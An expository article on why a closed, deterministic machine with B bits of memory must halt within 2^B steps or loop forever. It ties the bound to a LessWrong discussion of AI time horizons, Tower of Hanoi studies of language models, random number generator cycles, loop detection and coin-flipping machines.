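# Finite memory and the longest task an agent can complete: the 2^B repetition argument

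## The argument, its proof and its premises

The 2^B repetition argument sets a limit on how long a machine with finite memory can work on a task and still finish it. A bit holds either 0 or 1, so a memory of B bits can hold only 2^B different patterns. Suppose the machine always does the same thing when its memory holds the same pattern, and nothing reaches it from outside. If it keeps running, a pattern must eventually recur, and the machine then repeats the same steps forever. It must therefore finish the task before any pattern recurs.

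The argument comes from the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that deals with what machines can calculate and how much time and memory they need. It has been in textbooks since at least the 1960s. In 2025, a commenter in a discussion of artificial intelligence used it to argue that not even people can complete tasks of unlimited length.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The discussion began on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, with a short post by Jacob Pfau about when AI models could take over AI research. The discussion was online by 1 November 2025. Pfau proposed the name "escape velocity" for the moment when the models' time horizon starts to grow by more than an hour every hour.

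Time horizon is a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. To find it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on software tasks that lasted from one second to 30 hours, let AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

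p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the geometric mean time of the people who succeeded at the task, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number to a probability, with zero becoming one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. On this measure, the 2019 language model GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. An agent would have an infinite horizon if its success rate stayed above one half however long the task.

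One commenter replied to Pfau that people already have an infinite horizon, on an idealised version of the measure that nobody could carry out in practice. Some tasks would, in principle, take people 30 years, and people can do them, so the human horizon is at least 30 years. The same reasoning works for any other length. The commenter admitted that this is close to a tautology. METR takes the length of most tasks from the people who succeeded at them, so a task usually has a place on the scale because somebody finished it. An AI that matched people evenly across all tasks would get the same infinite score, though forecasters disagree about whether artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. In practice, only 286 of the 558 human attempts that Kwa and colleagues drew on for METR's two sets of longer tasks succeeded.

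Another commenter objected that human memory is finite, so a person cannot complete tasks that need more memory than they have. Finite memory also limits which of the remaining tasks a person could complete, even if they lived forever. After 2^B units of time, a person with B bits of memory must be repeating an earlier stretch, so they can never complete a task that needs longer than that.

The two positions are partly compatible. If the objection is right, nobody can finish a task that takes more than 2^B steps, so a scale based on finishing times cannot include one. People would pass every task on the scale, and the scale would have an upper limit.

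Pfau thought his concept was useful whatever the human horizon turned out to be, and he considered two ways of making that horizon finite. The first was to time the tasks on some stronger class of beings. The second was to count people as incapable of problems on which human progress amounts to random search, or to building general tools in the hope that they help. People might be exponentially slower on such problems than an agent that was up to the task. He was not particularly happy with either idea. The second introduces a limit unrelated to memory, since a person can have plenty of unused states and still be hopelessly slow.

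### The proof

In the proof, a machine's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next, including any program or weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that can change while it runs. A step is one application of the machine's rule, which takes it from one state to the next. The machine halts, or stops running, when it reaches a state in which the task is finished. It is deterministic if its present state determines the next one. It is a closed system if it receives no input while it runs and cannot store anything outside its own B bits.

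B is the number of bits needed to record the whole state. For a real computer, B is larger than the capacity of the memory chips, because the contents of the processor's registers and its current position in the program also affect what the computer does next.

Let x(t) be the machine's state after t steps, with x(0) as its starting state. Because the machine is closed and deterministic, a single fixed rule f produces each state from the one before, so x(t+1) = f(x(t)). Suppose the machine has taken 2^B steps. Counting the start, its history is a list of 2^B + 1 states, but only 2^B different states exist. By the pigeonhole principle, two entries in the list must be the same, say x(i) = x(j) with i earlier than j. Applying f to both sides gives x(i+1) = x(j+1), applying it again gives x(i+2) = x(j+2), and so on. From step j onward, the machine therefore repeats the states x(i) to x(j−1) in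 the same order forever.

The machine cannot halt anywhere in that stretch, because it left every state there by taking another step, and a machine takes no step from a halting state. So a machine that halts never visits a state twice. It passes through at most 2^B states, and since it needs no step to reach its starting state, it takes at most 2^B − 1 steps.

A looping machine may pass through some states once before it enters the loop. These states and those in the loop total at most 2^B, so a machine that loops must return to an earlier state by step 2^B.

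A machine with two bits of memory can show both outcomes. It has four states, starts in 00, and halts if it reaches 11. The table below gives two versions of its rule, which differ in one entry.

| Present state | Next state, halting version | Next state, looping version |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 11 | stop | stop |

The halting version goes 00, 01, 10, 11 and stops after three steps, which is 2^2 − 1, the most that any two-bit machine can take before halting. The looping version goes 00, 01, 10 and then back to 01. It went from 01 to 10 the first time, so it will do the same again and never reach 11. The machine could do something different on its second visit to 01 if it had recorded the first, but that record would need a third bit.

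### The same count for Turing machines

Textbooks usually prove this for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a control unit that is always in one of a fixed number of control states. The control state is only a part of the machine's state in the sense above. The full state, which textbooks call a configuration, consists of the control state, the position of the head and everything on the tape. With q control states, s cells and k possible symbols, there are q possibilities for the control, s for the head and k for each separate cell, so the number of configurations is at most

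q × s × k^s

Har-Peled and Parthasarathy (2009), in *Linear Bounded Automata and Undecidability for CFGs*, apply this count to Turing machines whose head never leaves the part of the tape that the input occupies. If such a machine runs for more steps than it has configurations, it must be looping. We can therefore test whether it halts by simulating it for as many steps as it has configurations. If it is still running by then, it will run for ever.

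The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no test of this kind can work for every program. The two results are compatible because Turing's machines have an unlimited tape. You can confirm that a program with unlimited memory halts by seeing it halt, but if it keeps running, there may be no point at which you can safely stop waiting, as there is with a limited tape. Running the test requires enough memory to store the machine's configuration and a counter that can go as high as the number of configurations, which together take about twice the memory of the machine being tested.

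Memory is fixed here only for a given input, since a longer input brings a longer tape. For any one input, the count holds and halting is decidable. But Har-Peled and Parthasarathy also prove that no algorithm can decide whether a machine of this kind accepts at least one input. That question involves tapes of every length, and no single count covers them all.

To get from tape to bits, take the logarithm of the count to base 2:

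B = s · log₂ k + log₂ s + log₂ q, rounded up

A machine with 10 control states and 100 cells that each hold 0 or 1 has at most 10 × 100 × 2^100 configurations, about 1.3 × 10^33. B is therefore 110, of which the tape's contents account for 100. On longer tapes the contents account for nearly all of B, and the longest possible run grows exponentially with the number of cells.

Computer scientists write the result as SPACE(s) ⊆ TIME(2^O(s)). The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that some Turing machine can solve with a number of cells proportional to s. The right side is the set that some machine can solve in a number of steps exponential in s, with any constant factor allowed in the exponent. *Space Complexity*, a lecture from MIT's course 6.045, argues that a machine that runs past the bound has repeated a configuration and will never halt. Course notes from the University of Waterloo,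 also titled *Space Complexity*, start with a machine that always halts and conclude that it cannot have repeated a configuration, so it takes no more steps than it has configurations.

A small memory can keep a machine busy for a long time because, as the MIT lecture explains, a machine can reuse space but not time. Waterloo's *Space Complexity* illustrates this with the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A machine can try one choice, erase it, write down the next and continue until it finds one that works or has tried them all. At any moment it stores only the formula, a single choice and some scratch work, but with n variables it may have to go through all 2^n choices.

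The MIT lecture is also relevant to the commenter's other claim, that some tasks need more memory than an agent has. The space hierarchy theorem in *Space Complexity* states that if one memory limit grows faster than another as inputs get longer, machines with the larger limit can solve problems that no machine with the smaller limit can solve, however long it runs.

Minsky (1967) made the point about repetition in *Computation*, long before the forum did. He observed that a finite-state machine "left completely to itself" eventually falls into a perfectly periodic pattern, whose period cannot be longer than the number of the machine's internal states. But he suspected that arguments resting chiefly on "the mere finiteness" of a machine may not have much significance, because the period can be so long. A machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with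 about 300,000 digits. Minsky wrote that even if such a machine ran at the frequency of cosmic rays, the time over which galaxies evolve would be nothing compared with the time it needs to go through all those states once.

A million bits is 125 kilobytes, far less than one phone photo. So for almost any machine in ordinary use, the bound is true, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about why a particular task failed. In the preface to the same book, Minsky wrote that there is no reason to suppose machines have limitations that people do not share. The LessWrong commenter similarly extended a limit on finite machines to people.

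### The premises

The proof depends on five premises:

- The memory is fixed: the machine has B bits when it starts and gains none later.
- The machine is a closed system, so that nothing enters while it runs and it has no notebook or other outside storage.
- It is deterministic, so that the same state always leads to the same next state.
- It moves in discrete steps, from one state to the next with nothing in between.
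- The task must end, which is to say that success means reaching a halting state.

MIT's *Space Complexity* pictures a machine as a graph, with a dot for each configuration and an arrow from each dot to every configuration that can come next. In a deterministic machine at most one arrow leaves each dot, so a run that returns to a dot must leave it the same way as before. If some dots have two or more arrows, a run may return to a dot and leave by a different arrow, so the same state no longer guarantees the same future, as the proof requires. The number of dots is unchanged, so if any path leads from the start to a halting dot, the shortest one still visits no dot twice and takes fewer than 2^B steps, but an actual run need not follow it.

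The proof limits the number of discrete steps, whereas the commenter spoke of units of time. To convert steps to time, we need to know the longest a single step can take. At a billion steps a second, a machine with 40 bits must finish within about 18 minutes or not at all. With 60 bits, the limit is about 36 and a half years, slightly more than the 30-year task in the exchange.

As for the last premise, much useful work has no end. Programmers deliberately write event loops, the parts of programs that wait for the next click or keystroke and respond to it, as infinite loops. A traffic light that repeats the same few states for forty years is also working as intended.

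### A limit in one direction only

The bound is an upper limit. A closed deterministic machine with B bits cannot complete any task that takes it 2^B steps or more, but the bound does not guarantee that it can complete every shorter task. Even with two bits, few rules get near the limit. Each of the machine's three non-halting states can lead to any of the four states, so there are 4^3 = 64 possible rules. If the machine starts in 00, 38 of these rules loop forever. Of the 26 that halt, 16 do so after one step, 8 after two steps, and 2 after the full three.

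A task can also take few steps and still need more memory than the machine has. Adding two 100-digit numbers column by column takes about a hundred rounds of very simple work, and a machine with 20 bits could in principle run for about a million steps before it had to repeat a state. But the two numbers alone take up about 665 bits, and in a closed system they have to be in memory at the start, so this machine cannot hold them. The commenter was right to list the shortage of memory separately from the limit of 2^B.

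It is also unclear how much time problems need when memory is scarce. A machine that solves satisfiability by trying every choice takes exponentially many steps, but a cleverer machine might not. MIT's *Space Complexity* describes a more general question as fundamental and unanswered, namely whether machines can solve in polynomial time every problem that they can solve with polynomial memory. ("Polynomial" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.) According to Waterloo's *Space Complexity*, the prevailing belief is that they cannot, but there is no proof. The exponential bound holds for every machine that halts, but nobody has yet proved that any problem in this class needs close to that much time on the best machine.

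The bound also does not directly limit the time horizon that started the discussion, because it applies to the agent's own steps, while a time horizon is measured in the hours people need. An AI with a better method might finish in an afternoon a task that takes people a century. For people, a limit on steps does limit the horizon, because the horizon is measured by how long they take, and the commenter had people in mind.

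The commenter also assumed that humans have unlimited lifespans, while acknowledging that real humans do not. A finite lifespan can only lower the limit on task length. An agent that can take at most N steps before it dies or breaks down cannot complete a task that needs more than N steps, and if N is smaller than 2^B − 1, it stops before it can pass through all 2^B states.

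## Counters, the Tower of Hanoi and random number generators

A binary counter takes as many steps as the 2^B bound allows. It starts with all B bits at 0, adds one at every step and halts when all are 1. To add one, it changes the rightmost 0 to 1 and every 1 to the right of it to 0. It passes through all 2^B states, so it takes 2^B − 1 steps. A 64-bit counter that adds one a billion times a second runs for 585 years. If the counter goes back to zero instead of halting, it repeats a cycle of 2^B states, the longest possible.

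Most random number generators in computers are also closed deterministic machines. The program starts from a number that the user supplies, applies a fixed rule repeatedly, and outputs numbers that look random. Users don't want the numbers to repeat, so designers look for rules with provably long cycles. Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published one of the most widely used generators, the Mersenne Twister, in 1998. It stores 624 words of 32 bits each, or 19,968 bits, but 31 of those have no effect on what comes later, which leaves 19,937. Its period (the length of its cycle) is 2^19937 − 1, a number with 6,002 digits. The generator therefore visits every state but one, the state with all bits at 0, which the rule turns into itself.

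Many random number generators have short periods because they have little memory. A list in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives the approximate periods of 15 generators. Eight of them repeat after 1.1 or 2.1 billion numbers (about 2^30 or 2^31). A modern processor could run through either cycle in a few seconds. The longest period on the list is 3 × 10^171.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi, like counters and generators, needs a very long run and very little memory, but unlike them it has a goal. The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time from the top of one peg to another and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The aim is to move the whole stack to the third peg.

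Before the largest disc can move, the other n − 1 discs must all be out of its way on a single peg. The player has to move that smaller stack there, move the largest disc once, and then move the smaller stack again to put it on top. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

T(n) = 2 · T(n − 1) + 1

Since T(1) = 1, this gives T(n) = 2^n − 1. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one.

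The memory needed to record a position grows much more slowly than the number of moves. Discs on the same peg can only lie in order of size, so you can record a position by writing down which peg each disc is on. With n discs there are 3^n positions, so recording one takes n · log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58 bits per disc. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a position fits in 32 bits. The solution passes through only 0.03% of the roughly 3.5 billion positions.

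A machine that follows the shortest solution can use even less memory, because it only has to count its moves. When a binary counter adds one, exactly one digit changes from 0 to 1, and that digit's position gives the disc to move: the smallest disc for the rightmost digit, the second smallest for the next, and so on. The count also determines which pegs the disc moves between. So a machine built for the purpose could list the moves for 20 discs with a 20-bit counter. If it makes at most one move per step, 19 bits would not be enough, because by the 2^B bound it would have to halt or repeat itself within 524,288 steps.

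### Language models on the puzzle

In 2025, AI researchers began to use the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out a long task in which every step is easy. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave it and three other puzzles to models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Several of these were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers explained the rules in the prompt and asked for a complete list of moves. They let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models read and write). They collected 25 answers from each model for each number of discs, checked every move with a simulator, and accepted any legal solution, even if not the shortest.

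Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, solved the puzzle with five discs almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with a few more discs their success rate fell to about zero. With eight discs, which need 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. The models did no better when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle.

Eight discs need only 13 bits to record a position, so these failures occurred far below any limit on memory. But the models had to track the position themselves, because the simulator used it to grade the answers and did not show it to them. They had to work it out from the moves they had already listed or write it into their working. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves with seven discs and then put disc 5 on a peg that held the smaller disc 3. It went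 on listing invalid moves until move 63 of the 127 it needed, where it wrote that all the discs had arrived.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that output limits explained much of the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a list for 12 discs takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 discs takes 82,000, which is more than the models could write. Some models also cut their lists short. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen then asked four models for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. When a model writes a program instead of a list, the computer that runs the program keeps track of the discs.

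Lawsen conceded that most models had collapsed before nine discs, well below the output limit, and suggested that they had wrongly estimated how much they could write. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs and pointed to how early the first mistakes came. I think they are right about the early mistakes, because a limit on output can explain why a list of moves breaks off, but not why it contains an illegal move after 40 moves.

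Accuracy can collapse in this way without any threshold in the model. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five discs, 53% for six, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine. Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a certain difficulty. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign that a model matches patterns instead of carrying out an algorithm. But by their own formula, a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips would also show an abrupt drop on the Tower of Hanoi.

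The evidence on whether the slips are random is mixed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to list the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution was useless. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, as it would if small random errors were accumulating. But Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude's first mistake came before move 50 with 12 discs and after move 100 with ten, which a constant error rate does not explain. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and it still collapsed at eight discs. With the usual randomness it solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. These findings can be consistent, since a model could make the same mistakes on every run and still have them scattered among the moves as if by chance.

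Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 did worse at the Tower of Hanoi when a program tracked the discs for them, the opposite of what we would expect if they failed because they lost track of the discs. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected both models to a program that held the position, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models' performance collapsed at fewer discs than when they had to write the whole solution at once. The models often went back to earlier positions and repeated the same moves. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

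These loops are different from the ones in the proof. The models could see the full history of their moves, so when the discs returned to an earlier position, the prompt was new and nothing forced the models to repeat themselves. The same is true of a trace in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), where a model had to sort eight numbers by swapping neighbours. From step 15 onward, it swapped the same two numbers back and forth.

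Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to make all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle, with a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini for each move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program copied that position into the next prompt, so no call needed the rest of the history.

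The program also put each move to a vote. It kept asking for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and it threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had found that such answers were more often wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. With a required lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

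1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves, about the rate the researchers saw for short answers, has less than one chance in 10^455 of making just over a million moves correctly. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong one wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of a perfect solution is 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move.

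The calculation assumes that p is above one half on every move. That seems to hold for the Tower of Hanoi, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the assumption fails on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of n pieces have to change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Each call again received only the current position. The models almost never erred on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, and on those moves extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 pieces a side, or 288 moves, in 96% of runs, but it never solved it with 15 pieces a side, or 255 moves, because of one hard move.

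Pushkin and Abbé got past most of the hard moves by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes differed. They pooled the predictions that started from the current position with those that started from the previous one. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle in every run.

### Most rules repeat early

Counters and the Mersenne Twister come close to the 2^B bound because people designed their rules to do so. A rule picked at random does far worse. Take a machine with N states, and choose the successor of each state at random from all N. After k steps without a repeat, the machine has visited k + 1 states, so its next step leads back to one of them with probability (k + 1)/N. The chance that it gets through k steps without a repeat is

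(1 − 1/N) · (1 − 2/N) · … · (1 − k/N) ≈ e^(−k²/2N)

Adding up these chances for every k gives the average number of steps before a repeat, about √(πN/2). The same arithmetic explains why a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday.

| Bits | Average steps before a repeat | Time at a billion steps a second | Time to pass through every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82,000 | 0.08 milliseconds | 4.3 seconds |
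| 64 | 5.4 billion | 5.4 seconds | 585 years |
| 128 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 733 years | 1.1 × 10^22 years |

A 64-bit machine has 1.8 × 10^19 states, but under a random rule it typically repeats a state after 5.4 billion steps. A counter with half as many bits gets about as far.

A random rule is also very unlikely to finish a task. If only one of the N states is a halting state, a random rule reaches it with probability about √(π/2N). For the two-bit machines in the previous section, 26 of the 64 possible rules halted. For 64-bit machines, about one rule in 3.4 billion halts.

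Early repetition comes largely from different states that lead to the same next state. Once two runs merge, they never separate, and some states become unreachable. If the rule is reversible, so that every state has exactly one predecessor, the machine can only repeat by returning to its starting state. With N states, a random reversible rule takes (N + 1)/2 steps on average to return, about half the maximum.

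In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Knuth describes learning in 1959 that a complicated rule does not prevent early repetition. He tried to build a "super-random" generator that turned one ten-digit number into the next. The first digit determined how many rounds of scrambling to apply, from one to ten, and the second determined where in the list of operations each round began. The operations included squaring the number and keeping its middle digits, swapping its two halves, and subtracting one from every nonzero digit. Knuth wanted the program to be so complicated that nobody could tell what it did by reading the code without comments.

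When he ran it, it almost immediately reached 6065038420, which the rule turns into itself, so the generator repeated that number forever. From another starting value, it began to repeat after 7,401 numbers, with a period of 3,178.

The first result was a coincidence, since a random rule on ten-digit numbers has only about one chance in 80,000 of ending at a number that leads to itself. Even without it, such a rule would repeat after about 125,000 steps on average, out of ten billion possible numbers. The run from the second start was much shorter than that, and a random rule would repeat that soon less than 1% of the time. One likely reason is that some of Knuth's operations can turn different numbers into the same one, and the generator applied them several times per step.

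John von Neumann's middle-square method, which he suggested in about 1946, has the same weakness. It squares the last number and takes the middle digits as the next one. Knuth reports that G. E. Forsythe tried it on four-digit numbers from 16 starting values. Twelve of them ended in the cycle 6100, 2100, 4100, 8100, and two ended at zero. With 38-bit numbers, N. Metropolis got about 750,000 numbers before the sequence degenerated. That is close to the 657,000 steps the formula gives for a random rule, and a tiny fraction of the 275 billion possible numbers.

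Knuth also considered rules in which the next number depends on two or more earlier ones. This gives the generator more states, but Pemantle (2004) showed in *Cycles in random k-ary maps* that choosing such a rule at random works just as poorly.

A well-chosen simple rule can run much longer than a random one before repeating. George Marsaglia devised a generator that people can run in their heads by multiplying the last digit of a two-digit number by six and adding the first digit. Cook (2025) notes in *Cycles in Marsaglia's mental RNG* that the generator goes from 99 to 63 and then to 24, where it enters a cycle. That cycle contains every number from 1 to 58, whereas a random rule on 100 states would repeat after about 12 steps.

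### Detecting a loop

Robert Floyd found a method of detecting loops that stores only two states, and Knuth sets it as an exercise. The more obvious method is to record every state and compare each new one with the list, which would grow to billions of entries for a 64-bit machine with a random rule.

Floyd's method runs two copies of the machine from the same start. In each turn, the slow copy takes one step and the fast copy takes two. If the machine halts, the fast copy halts first. If the machine enters a loop of λ states after μ steps, both copies are in the loop after μ turns. The fast copy then gains one step on the slow copy every turn, so the two first reach the same state after at least μ and at most μ + λ turns.

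The looping two-bit machine from the previous section goes 00, 01, 10, 01, 10 and so on. After one turn, the slow copy is at 01 and the fast copy is at 10. After two turns, both are at 10, and the observer knows that the machine will never halt. The observer can then find where the loop begins by putting one copy back at the start and moving both one step per turn. They next meet at 01, the first state in the loop. This works because the copies are now a whole number of laps apart.

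Richard Brent's method from 1977 needs only one running copy. It saves the state after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 steps and so on, replacing the previous one each time, and compares every new state with the saved one. Eventually it saves a state inside the loop and keeps it long enough for the machine to return to it. The number of steps between the two visits is the length of the loop.

With either method, an observer needs at least 2B bits, plus some working memory, to check a machine with B bits for repeated states. A machine cannot check its entire memory this way, because any record of an earlier visit is part of the state that recurs. It can set aside part of its memory and apply the step-counting test from the previous section to the rest. For example, a 64-bit machine could work in 32 bits, by a fixed rule that uses only those bits, and count steps in the other 32. It could then work for at most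 about 4.3 billion steps, whereas a 64-bit counter could run for 1.8 × 10^19.

Floyd's and Brent's methods assume that the observer can see the machine's whole state. Finding the cycle is harder for someone who sees only the output, because different states can produce the same output. Peretz (2013), in *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata*, studied observers who read a repeating stream of bits and know only that its cycle is no longer than n. He proved that if a deterministic observer must find the exact length, its memory in bits times the number of steps must be at least some constant times n². An observer who makes random choices can find the length in about 4n steps, with memory that grows roughly as the square root of n and a less than 1/n chance of error.

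For a machine with B bits, n can be as large as 2^B. A deterministic observer who wants an answer within a fixed number of cycles therefore needs memory proportional to 2^B, exponentially more than the machine has.

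## Machines that flip coins

The looping two-bit machine in the first section went 00, 01, 10, 01, 10 and so on forever, because 10 always led back to 01. Suppose it flips a coin whenever it is at 10. On heads it goes to 11 and halts, and on tails it goes back to 01. It still has only four states and may visit some of them many times, but repeating a state no longer means it will loop forever. Each visit to 10 has a 50% chance of ending the run, so the machine halts after five steps on average. The chance that it is still running after 20 visits to 10 is about one in a million.

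The coin is part of the machine's rule and provides no information about the task, so I still call such a machine closed. But the flips must come from a physical source of chance, such as electrical noise. If a computer gets them from a program like the Mersenne Twister, the program's memory counts towards B, the whole system is deterministic, and the 2^B bound still applies.

### Waiting for a run of heads

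A machine that flips coins can run far longer than 2^B steps and still halt. For example, a machine could flip a fair coin at every step and halt after a certain number of heads in a row. It stores only the length of the current run of heads, which grows by one on heads and resets to zero on tails. With 3 bits it has eight states, for runs of 0 to 7, so it can wait for seven heads in a row.

Let E(k) be the average number of flips it takes to get k heads in a row. The machine must first get k − 1 in a row and then flip once more. Half the time that flip is heads and the machine halts. Otherwise it starts again from zero, so

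E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + E(k)/2

This rearranges to E(k) = 2 · E(k − 1) + 2. Since E(0) = 0, we get E(k) = 2^(k+1) − 2, which is twice the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi with k discs. Getting seven heads in a row takes 254 flips on average, whereas a deterministic 3-bit machine either halts within 7 steps or never halts.

The number of flips varies a lot from run to run. One run in 128 ends after the first seven flips, about half end within 178, and about 2% last more than 1,000. The machine may still halt however long it has been running, so an observer can't use the step-counting test from the first section to show that it never will.

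There is still a limit on the average. Let N = 2^B be the number of states. Suppose that the machine flips at most one fair coin per step, and that some path leads to halting from every state it can get into. As in the first section, the shortest such path has at most N − 1 steps. The machine takes each step of that path with probability at least 1/2. Whatever state it is in, it therefore halts within the next N − 1 steps with probability at least 1/2^(N−1). If it doesn't, it has at least the same chance over the following N − 1 steps. On average it needs at most 2^(N−1) of these stretches, so

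average number of steps ≤ (N − 1) · 2^(N−1)

Since N is itself 2^B, this limit is doubly exponential in the number of bits, and each extra bit roughly squares it.

| Bits | Most steps before halting, no coin | Average flips, waiting machine | Limit on the average, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 7 | 254 | 896 |
| 6 | 63 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5.8 × 10^20 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 9.2 × 10^310 |

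On average, a waiting machine with 6 bits runs for only one step fewer than the 64-bit counter in the previous section. With 10 bits, the average is about 2^1024 flips.

The limit depends on the coin being fair. If a machine halts at each step with probability one in a billion, it runs for a billion steps on average and needs only one bit, to record whether it has halted. With a sufficiently biased coin, the average can be as long as you like. But a machine that has only a fair coin must wait for 30 heads in a row to get odds of about one in a billion, and it needs five bits to count them.

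The limit also fails if the machine can reach a state from which it can never halt. It may then run forever, so its average running time is infinite.

A machine that flips few coins can't run much longer than a deterministic one before halting. It is deterministic between flips, so if it repeats a state without flipping a coin in between, it loops forever. A halting run with k flips therefore takes fewer than (k + 1) · 2^B steps. *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* (2011) applies the same reasoning to machines that read an input, and adds that if a run never halts and has finitely many flips, it must end in a deterministic loop.

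### Morris's approximate counter

Coins can also save memory when an approximate count is good enough. *Counting Large Numbers of Events in Small Registers* (Morris, 1978) describes a program that had to count many kinds of event with only 8 bits for each. An 8-bit register can count to 255, and some of the events occurred much more often than that. *Optimal Bounds for Approximate Counting* (Nelson and Yu, 2020) identifies the program as typo, a spellchecker that kept a count for each of the 26^3 = 17,576 combinations of three letters.

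One simple solution is to flip a coin at every event, count the event only on heads, and double the result at the end. After 400 events, this estimate is within 40 of the truth 95% of the time. But after a single event the estimate is either 0 or 2, so it is always wrong by 100%. Morris couldn't accept such large relative errors for small counts.

He decided to store roughly the logarithm of the count. In the simplest version, a register value of v represents an estimate of 2^v − 1 events, so the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15. At each event, the program adds one to v with probability 1/2^v and otherwise leaves it alone. The first event always changes the register from 0 to 1. The second changes it to 2 half the time, so the estimate is then 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the average is 2, which is correct. The average stays correct after that because a change from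 v to v + 1 raises the estimate by 2^v and happens with probability 1/2^v, so each event adds exactly one to the average estimate.

A single estimate can still be far off. After n events its standard deviation is about 0.7n. To reduce the error, Morris made the steps between neighbouring values smaller. His general formula for the estimate is

n_v = a · ((1 + 1/a)^v − 1)

and the program adds one to v with probability (a/(a + 1))^v. Setting a = 1 gives the simple version. A larger a makes the estimate more accurate but lowers the highest count the register can hold. The standard deviation after n events is √(n(n − 1)/2a).

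In Morris's example, where a = 30, an 8-bit register can count to about 130,000, which would take an exact counter 17 bits. The standard deviation is about an eighth of the true count, and 95% of the time the error is less than 24% of the count. Near the top of the range, only about one event in 4,100 changes the register. The program can look up the 255 probabilities in a table instead of calculating powers as it counts.

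Since v is roughly the logarithm of n, storing it takes roughly log log n bits. Nelson and Yu worked out how much memory the task needs in general. To be within a fraction ε of the true count, except with probability δ, a counter needs about

log log n + log(1/ε) + log log(1/δ)

bits, up to a constant factor, unless an exact counter would need fewer. Earlier analyses of Morris's method had log(1/δ) as the last term. With that term, reducing the chance of failure from one in a thousand to one in a million would cost about ten more bits, and with Nelson and Yu's term it costs about one. They showed that Morris's own counter achieves this if the program also keeps an exact count while the numbers are small.

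They also proved that no method can do much better. They showed how to turn any randomised counter into a deterministic one with the same memory but a higher chance of failure, which depends on how much memory it has. If the randomised counter used too little memory, this would produce a correct deterministic counter with far fewer than log n bits, which is impossible.

The saving matters most for programs that keep many counts. The database Redis, for example, uses approximate counters to track how often users have recently requested each item. But an approximate counter would not work for the Tower of Hanoi, because the machine needs the exact count to find the next move.

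### Recognising strings with a coin race

Coin flips also allow a machine with fixed memory to solve problems that no deterministic machine with fixed memory can solve. One example is checking whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The string can be any length and is on a tape that the machine can read but not change.

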